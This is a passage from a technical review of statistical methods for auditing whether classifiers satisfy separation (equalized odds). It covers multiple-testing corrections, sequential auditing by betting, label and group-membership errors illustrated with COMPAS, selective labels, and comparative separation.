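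The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so all five flags in any one audit could be false. If no group has a violation, every flag is false, so the procedure also limits the chance of any false alarm. This makes it good enough for deciding whether separation fails somewhere. A regulator that wants to penalize an operator for its treatment of a particular group should prefer Holm.

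### Bounds and flags for overlapping groups

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide a method for each aim. They measure each group's disparity against a target, as the later empirical likelihood papers do. To bound the disparities of all groups at once, they use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity has moved from its value in the original data, on a scale that allows for the group's size.
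3. Record the largest movement in any group.
4. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

Converting this percentile back to each group's scale gives the margin to subtract from the group's observed disparity. In large samples, all the resulting lower bounds hold simultaneously with 95 percent probability. Overlapping groups share people, so their errors are correlated. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation, while the Bonferroni correction has to allow for the worst case. Very small groups get wide margins, because below a chosen size (1 percent of the sample in the experiments), halving a group's size quadruples its margin.

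The guarantee is only approximate in smaller samples. With a target of 90 percent, the bounds held for all groups in 81 to 87 percent of simulated samples of 200 cases, and in 88 to 91 percent of samples of 1,600. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues tested the simplest version of the bootstrap against a 95 percent target. It reached 89 to 93 percent with 2,000 to 8,000 cases, so the chance of a false alarm was 7 to 11 percent instead of 5. Most of these simulations used squared prediction errors, one experiment by Cherian and Candès recorded whether a prediction interval contained the true value, and none measured a classifier's error rates.

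Cherian and Candès flag groups by calculating a p-value for each and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. They chose this approach because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness. They applied it to false positive rates in COMPAS, though separation also requires equal false negative rates. With the false discovery rate limited to 10 percent, they flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average for all defendants with no new arrest. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. Among Black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the younger ones, but the method also flagged nearly every other group under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

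Their proof allows groups to overlap if the measure is 0 or 1 for each person, as it is for error rates. It assumes the target is known, but the COMPAS analysis used an average estimated from the same data as its target. In simulations that also estimated the target, the share of false flags stayed well below the limit. A full audit of separation would also test true positive rates and check for rates that are too low. The proof does not cover that combination, because a group's p-values for "too high" and "too low" move in opposite directions.

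Tang and colleagues apply the same procedure to p-values from empirical likelihood. Their proof covers only groups that do not overlap. Their COMPAS example concerns independence, but the procedure also works for error rates within one label.

### When the p-values are not valid

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works only if its inputs are valid p-values. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 separate groups of about 38 each. No group's disparity exceeded the tolerance, and the target for false flags was 5 percent. They compared their certification test with two more sensitive variants meant for early warning.

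| Method | False flagging rate, normal data | False flagging rate, skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Certification test | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Early-warning variant | 18–28% | 25–40% |
| More sensitive early-warning variant | 26–90% | 25–85% |

The ranges cover different population disparities within the tolerance, and the most sensitive variant did worst when the disparity was exactly at the limit. Tang and colleagues designed both variants to reject more often there and did not claim that they control false flags. But the variants also failed when the disparity was zero, where in theory the rate should be correct in large samples. This is probably because the procedure compares the smallest of 26 p-values with 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. A large-sample approximation can be adequate around 5 percent but far off at 0.2 percent.

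In a simulation with normally distributed data, where half of the groups were in violation with disparities twice the tolerance, the most sensitive variant found 58 percent of the violations and the certification test found 19 percent. Their false flagging rates were 16 and 4 percent, respectively. The simulation used a general average rather than an error rate, so an auditor of error rates in groups this small should check the false alarm rate by simulation before relying on any of the three.

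### Searching for groups

An auditor who does not know in advance which groups to test may pick the one with the smallest p-value, but that p-value must still be corrected for the number of groups examined. Without the correction, this approach produces a false alarm 84 percent of the time with 36 independent groups and one error rate. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to choose a short list of groups and the other to test them.

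The algorithm in *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) tests whether a model's errors vary with each available characteristic, such as age or education, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics. If any result is significant, it splits the data where the difference is clearest and repeats the tests in both parts.

For a continuous characteristic such as age, the algorithm sorts people by age and adds up their residuals R, the predictions minus the true values. After k people the sum is

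S_k = Σ_{i≤k} (R_i − R̄) / (σ√n)

where R̄ is the average residual and σ the standard deviation. If residuals have nothing to do with age, the sum wanders around zero and its largest absolute value exceeds 1.358 in only about 5 percent of samples. The test thus covers every possible age limit at once. A second version of FairTree tests possible splits by shuffling.

Debelak simulated 1,000 datasets per condition with five characteristics, one of which could affect the errors. When none affected them, the version with running sums falsely reported a difference in 2.0 to 4.6 percent of datasets, and the shuffling version did so in 3.2 to 5.4 percent. SliceLine, an existing search tool, detected nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it falsely reported a difference in 94 percent of datasets with 100 people and 3 percent of those with 1,000.

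With 500 people and a difference of 0.2 between two groups' average residuals, the running-sum test had 94 percent power to detect the difference, while the shuffling test had only 9 percent. The shuffling test probably had less power because it compares squared errors, and a shift of 0.2 changes the average squared error by only about 0.04. When the disadvantaged group was 50 of the 500 people, the running-sum test's power fell to 32 percent, even though the difference was slightly larger, at 0.25.

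The Type I error rates apply to the first split. After a real difference causes a split, the algorithm tests each part again, with new chances of a false alarm. It can also attribute bias to the wrong characteristic. When essay topic caused the bias and gender was only correlated with topic, running sums identified the cause correctly in 66 percent of datasets.

FairTree does not test separation, and it can report bias in a system that satisfies it. The lender in the first section satisfies separation because it approves 80 percent of good payers and 20 percent of bad payers in both groups. But its average residual is −0.16 in the group where 90 percent would repay and 0 in the group where 50 percent would, so with enough data FairTree would report bias. Running the search separately for each label solves this, because within a label the residual differs from the prediction only by a constant.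 The auditor would have to correct for running two searches, and Debelak did not test this use.

### Looking at the data as they arrive

Testing one system repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, much as testing many groups does. If the system satisfies separation and an auditor tests it at the 5 percent level every month on new people, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent.

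The chance of a false rejection rises more slowly if the auditor keeps adding cases to one dataset and tests the whole dataset each time, because successive results share most of their data. For a z-test, it is about 14 percent after five equally spaced tests and 19 percent after ten, and it keeps growing with further tests. A p-value is valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results, and an auditor with unlimited data who keeps adding cases until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually reject every system.

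Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that two groups' rates differ. To test false positive rates, the auditor takes one person with label 0 from each group in every round. The gambler starts with K₀ = 1, and after round t has

K_t = K_{t−1} × [1 + λ_t (Ŷ_t¹ − Ŷ_t⁰)]

Here Ŷ_t¹ and Ŷ_t⁰ are the predictions for the two people, and λ_t is the bet, a number between −1 and 1 that the auditor must choose before seeing the predictions. The auditor reports a violation as soon as K_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5 percent significance level.

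If the rates are equal, the average difference in predictions is zero and no bet can make wealth grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and plans to stop on reaching 20 therefore has expected wealth of at most 1. If p is the chance of ever reaching 20, then 20p ≤ 1, so p is at most 5 percent. This result, Ville's inequality, covers all rounds together, so the auditor can check the wealth after every case and stop at any time.

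Suppose λ is always 0.5. Wealth rises by half when the system flags only the person from group 1, halves when it flags only the person from group 0, and doesn't change when it treats both alike. Starting from 1, one round of each kind in that order takes wealth to 1.5, then to 0.75, where it stays in the third round. If the system instead flagged only the person from group 1 eight rounds in a row, wealth would grow from 1 to 25.6, and the auditor would reject.

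With the COMPAS false positive rates, this bet would reach 20 after about 65 pairs on average, and would need roughly 95 pairs for an 80 percent chance of reaching it. A one-sided z-test with a fixed sample size needs about 58 people per group for the same power. The bet needs more data because it allows testers to check the results at any time.

The example assumes that the auditor guessed the direction of the gap. In Chugg and colleagues' method, the auditor instead starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after every round based on the differences so far. When one group's cases arrive faster, the auditor waits until both groups have a new case and bets on the average of those that have accumulated.

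In experiments on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance, repeated permutation tests without correction occasionally detected a violation faster than tests based on betting, but only with false alarm rates of about 50 percent or more. Halving the significance level for each new batch is a valid correction, but permutation tests corrected this way usually took longer than betting to detect a violation.

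These experiments tested equal opportunity, which concerns only true positive rates. For equalized odds, Chugg and colleagues suggest playing several games at once. With two groups, one game tests true positive rates and another tests false positive rates, and the auditor rejects if the gambler's wealth in either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 when α = 0.05. When a system outputs scores, the method compares only their averages, so it misses differences in spread.

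The method also allows a tolerance ε. One gambler bets that group 1's rate is more than ε higher and another that it is more than ε lower, and the auditor subtracts ε from the difference before multiplying by the bet λ. The paper's range for λ includes negative values, which cannot be right here, because λ has to be zero or positive in both games. With a negative bet, a gambler would gain on average from a system with no gap, and the auditor would eventually reject it.

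### Auditing through queries

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) considers an outside auditor who can only send cases to a system and see its outputs. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a gap within 5 points. The auditor rejects or accepts the system when the log-likelihood ratio passes a limit, and otherwise continues for up to 4,000 queries.

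The tested neural networks predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table shows the results for equal opportunity across 20 runs per model when the auditor sees only decisions.

| Data and model | Gap in true positive rates | Rejected | Accepted | Inconclusive | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, longer training | 2.0 points | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |
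| California survey, brief training | 0.9 points | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1,257 |
| Adult census data, longer training | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| Adult census data, brief training | 8.2 points | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2,492 |

Most audits of the two models that exceeded the tolerance were inconclusive. The method did much better when testing for independence in the same census data, where the gaps were 17 points and about 200 queries were enough.

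With access to the network's logits (the numbers it computes before converting them to probabilities), the queries needed to test for independence in the California data fell from about 2,350 to 700. This access did not consistently help in tests for equal opportunity. Audits that use logits also test a different property, because they compare groups' average outputs rather than the decisions each group receives.

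The limits come from a classical test between two fully specified hypotheses, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for them here. Tests based on betting do offer a guarantee on error rates. The comparison with fixed samples in Pitsiorlas and colleagues' paper is also less informative than it looks. For equal opportunity in the Adult data, the fixed audit was right every time because it used all 3,362 people with label 1, and the gap among those same people defined the right answer. An audit of separation would also need a second sequence of queries for people with label 0, and true labels for everyone.

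### Using one test set for tuning and auditing

Reusing data usually produces false alarms when auditors do it, but more often produces missed violations when developers do it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with an 8-point gap in false positive rates, and runs a test with 80 percent power on each. If the results were independent, at least one version would pass 89 percent of the time. The actual chance is lower because the versions are tested on the same people and make similar mistakes, but it is still higher than the 20 percent chance that a single version would pass. The developer can then submit a version that passed, with a test result that looks sound.

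The same happens if the developer uses the audit data to choose a cut-off or the strength of a fairness penalty. Testing by betting doesn't prevent this, because it needs new cases in every round. The auditor has to keep a set of cases that the developer has never used, and replace it once its results have influenced the model. If data are scarce, the developer can tune on one part and the auditor can test once on the other, but the smaller sample reduces the test's power.

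### When the model changes

A test result applies to the model the auditor tested, and thorough audits can take months. The owner may want to replace the model before the audit ends (Ajarra and Basu, 2026, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*). An earlier proposal accepted an update only if it left the predictions on the audit cases unchanged, which in effect freezes the model. Ajarra and Basu instead ask the owner to declare the kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor then looks for models of those kinds with the same disparity as the current one.

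This approach was developed for statistical parity, where a single gap describes the disparity between two groups. For separation, an acceptable update would have to preserve the gaps in both true and false positive rates. Preserving a gap is useful only if it was acceptable to begin with.

A small update may not need a new audit if the old audit's range for the gap was far enough inside the tolerance. If an update changes the prediction for at most 0.5 percent of the people with label 0 in each group, it moves each false positive rate by at most 0.5 points and the gap by at most 1 point. In the earlier example with 1,000 people per group, the gap was between −2 and 4 points, so after the update it would be between −3 and 5, still within a tolerance of 5 for false positives. Larger updates require a new test on people whose data the developer has not used.

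Continuous monitoring can detect unannounced changes, including changes in the population. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test detected the change and kept its false alarm rate below the limit, while even the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded their limit.

Monitoring depends on bets that shrink when the groups' false positive rates are equal. If both rates were 30 percent and the bet stayed fixed at 0.5, the gambler would typically lose so much in 400 rounds that winning it back would take about 490 more, even if a gap as large as the one in COMPAS then appeared.

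## What if the true labels or the group memberships are wrong or missing?

Separation compares groups among people with the same true label, so a wrong label places a person among the wrong people, and a wrong group membership counts them toward the wrong group's results. Either error can create an apparent violation or hide a real one. A p-value doesn't reveal these errors, and a larger sample reduces sampling error without correcting them.

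### Wrong labels

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but recidivism datasets record only new arrests. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point out that the gap between reoffending and rearrest can vary by race. In US surveys, white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that policing contributes little to racial differences in arrests.

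Suppose a system rates 70 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of other defendants as high risk in each of two groups, so it satisfies separation for reoffending. The police arrest 90 percent of the reoffenders in group 1 but 50 percent of those in group 0, whatever their rating, and never arrest anyone by mistake.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders (rated high) | 500 (350) | 500 (350) |
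| Others (rated high) | 500 (100) | 500 (100) |
| New arrest recorded (rated high) | 450 (315) | 250 (175) |
| No new arrest recorded (rated high) | 550 (135) | 750 (275) |
| True positive rate in the records | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| False positive rate in the records | 24.5% | 36.7% |

In the records, the two groups' false positive rates differ by 12.1 points, with a z of 4.8, so an auditor would report a violation that doesn't exist. The system also appears to be biased against the group that the police watch less, because many of that group's reoffenders escaped arrest and their correct high ratings count as false positives.

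The same policing can hide a real violation. If the system gave a high rating to a third, rather than 20 percent, of group 1's non-reoffenders, the recorded false positive rates would both be 36.7 percent. The records would satisfy separation exactly, even though the true rates differed by 13.3 percentage points.

Even if the records are equally good for both groups, the recorded false positive rates can differ when the true rates are equal. Suppose the police catch half of all reoffenders in each group, but 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other reoffend. The same system then has recorded false positive rates of 46.9 and 28.8 percent, because the first group has a larger share of undetected reoffenders.

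### How much label error would change the result?

An auditor rarely knows how many labels are wrong, but can calculate what different amounts of error would do. Fogliato and colleagues assume that no one was arrested by mistake and that H people in a group reoffended without a new arrest. Those people are somewhere among the N₀ people with no recorded arrest, of whom the system rated F high. If it rated all the hidden reoffenders high, they are not really false positives. If it rated them all low, they are not really true negatives. The true false positive rate therefore lies between

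(F − H) / (N₀ − H) and F / (N₀ − H)

as long as H is small enough for both cases to be possible. The true positive rate has similar bounds.

In their COMPAS example, Fogliato and colleagues assume that the labels of Black defendants are correct and that 12 percent of white defendants are hidden reoffenders, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. With ProPublica's counts, the number of hidden reoffenders, H, is about 294, and the white false positive rate lies between 4.6 and 29.2 percent. The false positive rate of Black defendants is then about 16 to 40 points higher than that of white defendants, and their true positive rate is about 9 to 32 points higher. Both gaps are larger than the recorded ones if COMPAS rated between 23.5 and 52.3 percent of the hidden reoffenders high risk. This is plausible because those are the percentages it rated high risk among white defendants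 without and with a new arrest, respectively.

Under these assumptions, no amount of undetected reoffending by white defendants could make COMPAS satisfy separation. Even if all 349 white defendants with a high rating and no new arrest had reoffended, the white true positive rate would rise only to 64.9 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for Black defendants. The conclusion is weaker if some Black defendants also reoffended undetected, and Fogliato and colleagues extend their bounds to that case.

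Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate such calculations for many fairness measures and kinds of error. Their software reproduces the COMPAS bounds and lets the auditor change the assumptions, for example by allowing false arrests instead of missed offences. In one experiment, they trained a model on census data to satisfy equalized odds. When they assumed that up to 5 percent of labels could be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population could be missing from the data, the upper bound on the violation reached its maximum possible value.

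That is a worst case, in which every error falls where it does the most damage. It can be this bad because one group's members with a given label may make up less than 5 percent of a dataset, so the errors could affect all of them. Assumptions about where errors occur narrow the range considerably. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and they recommend starting with as few as possible.

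Label errors are hard to find from the labels alone. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) checks whether disagreements between a model and the human annotations are concentrated in one group. This check is less sensitive when the model has learned the annotators' systematic errors, so the paper treats the results as indicators of label bias rather than estimates of the error rate. Relabelling a random sample from each group with a more reliable method would provide such estimates.

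Wrong labels can also damage the model before anyone audits it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which flipping even a small share of one group's training labels affected the gap in true positive rates. A model trained on correct labels can still violate separation. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that 51 percent of maths graduates and 49 percent of statistics graduates pass. The most accurate prediction is that all the maths graduates pass and all the statistics graduates fail, which violates separation if men mostly studied maths and women mostly studied statistics.

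### Labels that exist only for some people

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This selective labels problem also affects courts, which can observe pretrial misconduct only among the defendants they release.

An auditor cannot test for equal opportunity using the same decisions that determined who has a label. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 good payers, and the lender approves 800 in one group and 500 in the other. The records contain 800 and 500 good payers, all of them approved, so both true positive rates appear to be 100 percent. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in true positive rates measured among accepted people is always zero.

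A common remedy is to train a model that predicts the missing labels. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 400 of them along with 100 who would not. The true positive rate is 80 percent, and 100 of the 500 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the model predicts that 50 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the measured rate is 400/450, or 88.9 percent. If it predicts 200, the rate is 400/600, or 66.7 percent. Two groups that the lender treats identically would appear to differ by 22 percentage points if the model made the low prediction for one group and the high prediction for the other.

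Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a tolerance if, roughly, both the measured gap and the difference between the groups' imputation errors are at most half that tolerance. Each group's error is taken relative to its share of positive labels after imputation. They estimate these errors by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. This works only if the lender has sometimes accepted such applicants, which it can ensure by approving a small random share of those it would otherwise reject.

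Weighting also assumes that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features would have had the same outcomes on average. That is doubtful if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) instead lets the auditor set limits on how far these averages may differ, and calculates the resulting ranges for true and false positive rates.

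In the example, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 44 to 100 percent if we know nothing about the 500 rejected applicants. If between 10 and 30 percent of them would have repaid, the rate is between 73 and 89 percent. An auditor might set such limits by checking whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans. In court data, random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges can provide similar limits.

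Rambachan and colleagues also report a "breakdown" level, which is how different rejected applicants would have to be for a disparity to disappear. They applied this to personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, but an auditor could also calculate a breakdown level for a gap in true positive rates.

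*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows when an alternative system would be more accurate for both groups than the existing one and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. The result that makes no assumptions about selection uses statistical parity to measure fairness, which doesn't involve labels. It therefore doesn't carry over to separation, where the missing labels affect the fairness measure too.

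### Guessed group memberships

US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so auditors often guess it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where each group lives. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

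Wrong guesses about group membership mix the groups. Suppose the true false positive rates are 40 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in group 0. Among people with label 0, suppose 80 percent of those guessed to be in group 1 and 10 percent of those guessed to be in group 0 are actually in group 1. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the predictions, the measured rates are 36 and 22 percent, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20.

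In practice, wrong guesses are often related to the predictions, and the gap can then grow instead. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show both effects in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age group and sex, and guessed race from names and addresses. The guessing method classified almost a third of Black voters as white.

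Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when race was taken from their reports. The gap was $3.42 when race was guessed, although mixing alone would have reduced it to $1.71. A likely reason is that the method correctly identifies Black people more often in mostly Black areas, where premiums may also be higher. Xin and colleagues found that the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and income and remained related to premiums after adjustment. They compared premiums without conditioning on a true label, but the same two effects can occur within a stratum of that label.

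Using each person's group probabilities keeps more information than using a single best guess of their group. In a census audit, *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) used these probabilities to estimate the best-identified disparity at 0.034, with a standard error of 0.017. The estimate using recorded race was 0.028. The data contained much less information about other comparisons between racial groups.

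A system can satisfy a fairness criterion for guessed groups but violate it for the real ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves this for independence, and the same can happen inside a stratum. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that even knowing the group probabilities exactly generally isn't enough to determine the gaps in true positive and true negative rates. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname and zip code belong to each group, and a lender approved half of the good payers among them. It might have approved half of the good payers in each group, or all of those in one group and none in the other. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest range that contains every gap consistent with the data. The range can be small if surname and zip code are good predictors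 either of people's groups or of both who gets a loan and who would repay it.

### Worst-case bounds from an attribute predictor

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, derive bounds that need less information. The auditor has a dataset with labels and predictions but no group memberships, and uses a second model to guess each person's group. The only other inputs are how often that model wrongly puts people in group 1 and in group 0, measured on separate data from the same population.

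The bound is simplest when both mistakes are equally common. Let u be the share of all people whom the model wrongly puts in group 1, and also the share it wrongly puts in group 0. For one label, let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of all people who have that label and a guessed membership in group 1 or group 0. Then

|true gap| ≤ |measured gap| + u (1/s₁ + 1/s₀)

In the worst case, all the wrong guesses fall in this stratum, everyone wrongly put in group 0 has a positive prediction, and everyone wrongly put in group 1 has a negative one. Moving these people to their real groups raises group 1's rate by u/s₁ and lowers group 0's by u/s₀. The formula holds if each group's measured rate lies between u/s and 1 − u/s, using that group's s. The auditor can check this condition.

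Suppose the model guesses sex wrongly for 2 percent of people, so u is 0.01. If the four combinations of label and guessed sex are equally common, the true gap can exceed the measured one by 8 points. If only 10 percent of people have the disease, and the model guesses that half of them are women, the true gap in true positive rates can exceed the measured one by 40 points. Even an accurate attribute predictor is therefore of little use for rare labels. The bounds also treat the measured rates as exact, so sampling error adds further uncertainty.

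In an experiment with chest X-rays, a network predicted patients' sex from the image with an error rate of 2.3 percent. Using these predictions, Bharti and colleagues certified that an abnormality detector's true positive rates for men and women differed by at most about 10 percentage points. After they adjusted the detector's predictions to minimize this bound, it fell to 6 points.

When the two kinds of wrong guess are not equally common, the lowest bound requires somewhat unequal rates for the guessed groups. In a simulation with such errors, equalizing the rates between guessed groups raised the worst-case gap in false positive rates.

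*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) extends worst-case bounds to two other criteria, both about whether predictions are right on average in each group. For separation, a sample of people with known groups, labels and predictions would be more useful than a better bound, because the only remaining error would be sampling error.

### Comparing pairs instead of labelling people

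Sometimes the label is a human judgement, such as an essay's grade. People tend to be more consistent when they say which of two essays is better than when they grade each one. Xi and colleagues therefore propose comparative separation, which replaces labels with comparisons. For a pair of people i and j, let Y_ij be 1 if i truly ranks higher and −1 if j does. Let Ŷ_ij be the system's ranking of the pair and A_ij their two groups, in order. Comparative separation requires

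Ŷ_ij ⟂ A_ij | Y_ij

They measure it with a pairwise true positive rate, TPR(a, b). This is the share of pairs that the system ranks correctly, out of those in which a member of group a truly ranks above a member of group b.

With binary labels, i ranks above j only if i has label 1 and j has label 0. With binary predictions, the system agrees only if it predicts 1 for i and 0 for j. For two people drawn independently, the probability of this is

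TPR(a, b) = TPR_a × TNR_b

where TNR, the true negative rate, is one minus the false positive rate. If separation holds, all four combinations of groups give the same product. For the converse, suppose the four products are equal. Then TPR₁ × TNR₁ = TPR₀ × TNR₁, and dividing by TNR₁ shows that the true positive rates are equal. Likewise, TPR₁ × TNR₁ = TPR₁ × TNR₀, and dividing by TPR₁ shows that the true negative rates are equal.

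The divisions are valid only if the rates are not zero, a condition that Xi and colleagues don't state. Suppose a system predicts 1 for everyone with label 0. Among people with label 1, it predicts 1 for 90 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0. Both true negative rates are zero, so all four products are zero, although the true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points.

The gap in the proof comes from ignoring ties. Xi and colleagues assume that the system ranks one person of every pair higher, but it often predicts the same class for both. If ties count as a third outcome, comparative separation also requires the share of reversed rankings, (1 − TPR_a) × (1 − TNR_b), to be equal for all combinations. In the example, this share is 10 percent when the higher-ranked person is from group 1 and 50 percent when that person is from group 0, which reveals the violation. Comparative separation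 is therefore equivalent to separation in the binary case, but equal pairwise true positive rates do not guarantee separation in such extreme cases.

Xi and colleagues test the criterion with two z-tests, one of whether TPR(1, 0) equals TPR(0, 1) and one of whether TPR(1, 1) equals TPR(0, 0). For the simulated classifier with 8-point gaps in opposite directions, TPR(1, 0) is 47.0 percent and TPR(0, 1) is 48.6 percent, while TPR(1, 1) is 53.8 percent and TPR(0, 0) is 42.6 percent.

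The pairwise tests need about twice as many pairs as an ordinary test needs labels. Suppose half of all people have label 1 and the two groups are equally large. Half of all random pairs then share a label, so they have no correct ranking. The other half are divided among four combinations of groups, so each pairwise rate is estimated from an eighth of the pairs, while each ordinary rate is estimated from a quarter of the people. In simulations, the pairwise tests detected the three violations 50, 73 and 82 percent of the time with 2,000 pairs, compared with 48, 79 and 79 percent for the ordinary test with 1,000 labels.

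Those simulations drew new people for every pair. In the experiments on real data, Xi and colleagues drew twice as many pairs as there were people in the test set, so each person appeared in four pairs on average. Pairs that share a person are not independent, which makes the z-tests' standard errors too small. For a system that satisfies separation with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a true negative rate of 60 percent, in a balanced test set, the standard errors should be about 36 percent larger. The two tests together would falsely detect a violation about 27 percent of the time, instead of 9.75 percent. This may explain much of the gap between the pairwise and ordinary tests on the German Credit data after Reweighing, where the pairwise tests detected a violation by sex in 35 percent of runs and the ordinary tests in 13.5 percent.

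The experiments derived all comparisons from existing labels, and Xi and colleagues leave a study with human judges to future work. Human judges may be biased against a group when comparing its members with others. They may also pick a winner between two people with the same label, which adds pairs that the theory leaves out.

### Pairs with numerical labels

Comparisons would be most useful for numerical labels, where ordinary tests are difficult. Xi and colleagues tried this with 284 tasks from a software project, each with the developers' estimate of the effort. The groups were 127 internal feature requests and 157 external requests to fix defects. A model predicted the effort from the text. Reweighting the training data reduced the estimated CMI from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of runs in which the pairwise tests found a violation fell only from 33.4 to 31.3 percent.

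Xi and colleagues suggest that both models may have had little bias, or that the two criteria may not be equivalent for numerical labels. Reused tasks may also have caused many false alarms, so the experiment can't settle the question.

A calculation shows that comparative separation can fail even when separation holds. Suppose marks average 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 0, with a standard deviation of 15 in each, and a system predicts each pupil's mark plus random noise that also has a standard deviation of 15. The noise has the same distribution for every pupil, so separation holds. In pairs with one pupil from each group, the system ranks the two correctly 79 percent of the time when the pupil from group 1 has the higher mark, but only 71 percent of the time when the pupil from group 0 does, because the marks in those pairs tend to be closer together. With enough pairs, the test would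 report this difference as a violation.

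## Does a violation of separation show that a system is unfair?

With enough reliable data, a test can show that people with the same true label receive different predictions in different groups, but not that this is wrong. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and researchers disagree about what a violation of separation implies about fairness.

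### Why a violation looks unfair

The basic argument is that people who behave alike deserve to be treated alike. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) says that if defendants with no new arrest get higher risk scores in one group than in another, those in the first group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. Suppose defendants rated high-risk get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and those rated low-risk get the shortest. Among defendants with no new arrest, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If a high rating adds 12 months, the COMPAS gap of 21.4 percentage points means that Black defendants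 with no new arrest get sentences 2.6 months longer, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

A second argument is that the system adds something the outcomes don't contain. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, with binary labels, separation prevents a system from enlarging the difference between groups. Let the base rate p be the share of a group with label 1. The share of the group with a positive prediction is then

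FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If both error rates are the same in all groups, the gap in positive predictions equals the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), so it can't exceed the gap in base rates. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again, a difference of 12 points. COMPAS rated 59 and 35 percent of them high risk, a difference of 24 points, which is twice the maximum possible under separation.

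### The conflict with sufficiency

According to Chouldechova, Northpointe responded to ProPublica by comparing how reliable COMPAS's high ratings were for each race, and found them about equally reliable. In ProPublica's counts, 63.0 percent of the Black defendants and 59.1 percent of the white defendants rated high had a new arrest. Northpointe's comparison tested part of sufficiency, the requirement that Y be independent of A given Ŷ, whereas ProPublica had tested separation.

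The two criteria are linked by an identity that Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, use in one of their proofs. The label and the prediction together carry a certain amount of information about the group. One can start with the label and add what the prediction contributes, or start with the prediction and add what the label contributes:

I(A; Y) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; A) + I(A; Y | Ŷ)

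The second term on the left is the violation of separation, and the second term on the right is the violation of sufficiency. For COMPAS, in nats,

0.00706 + 0.02237 = 0.02802 + 0.00141

COMPAS therefore violates both criteria, but it violates separation about 16 times as much as sufficiency. The violation of sufficiency comes mainly from the low ratings, where 35.0 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 28.8 percent of white defendants.

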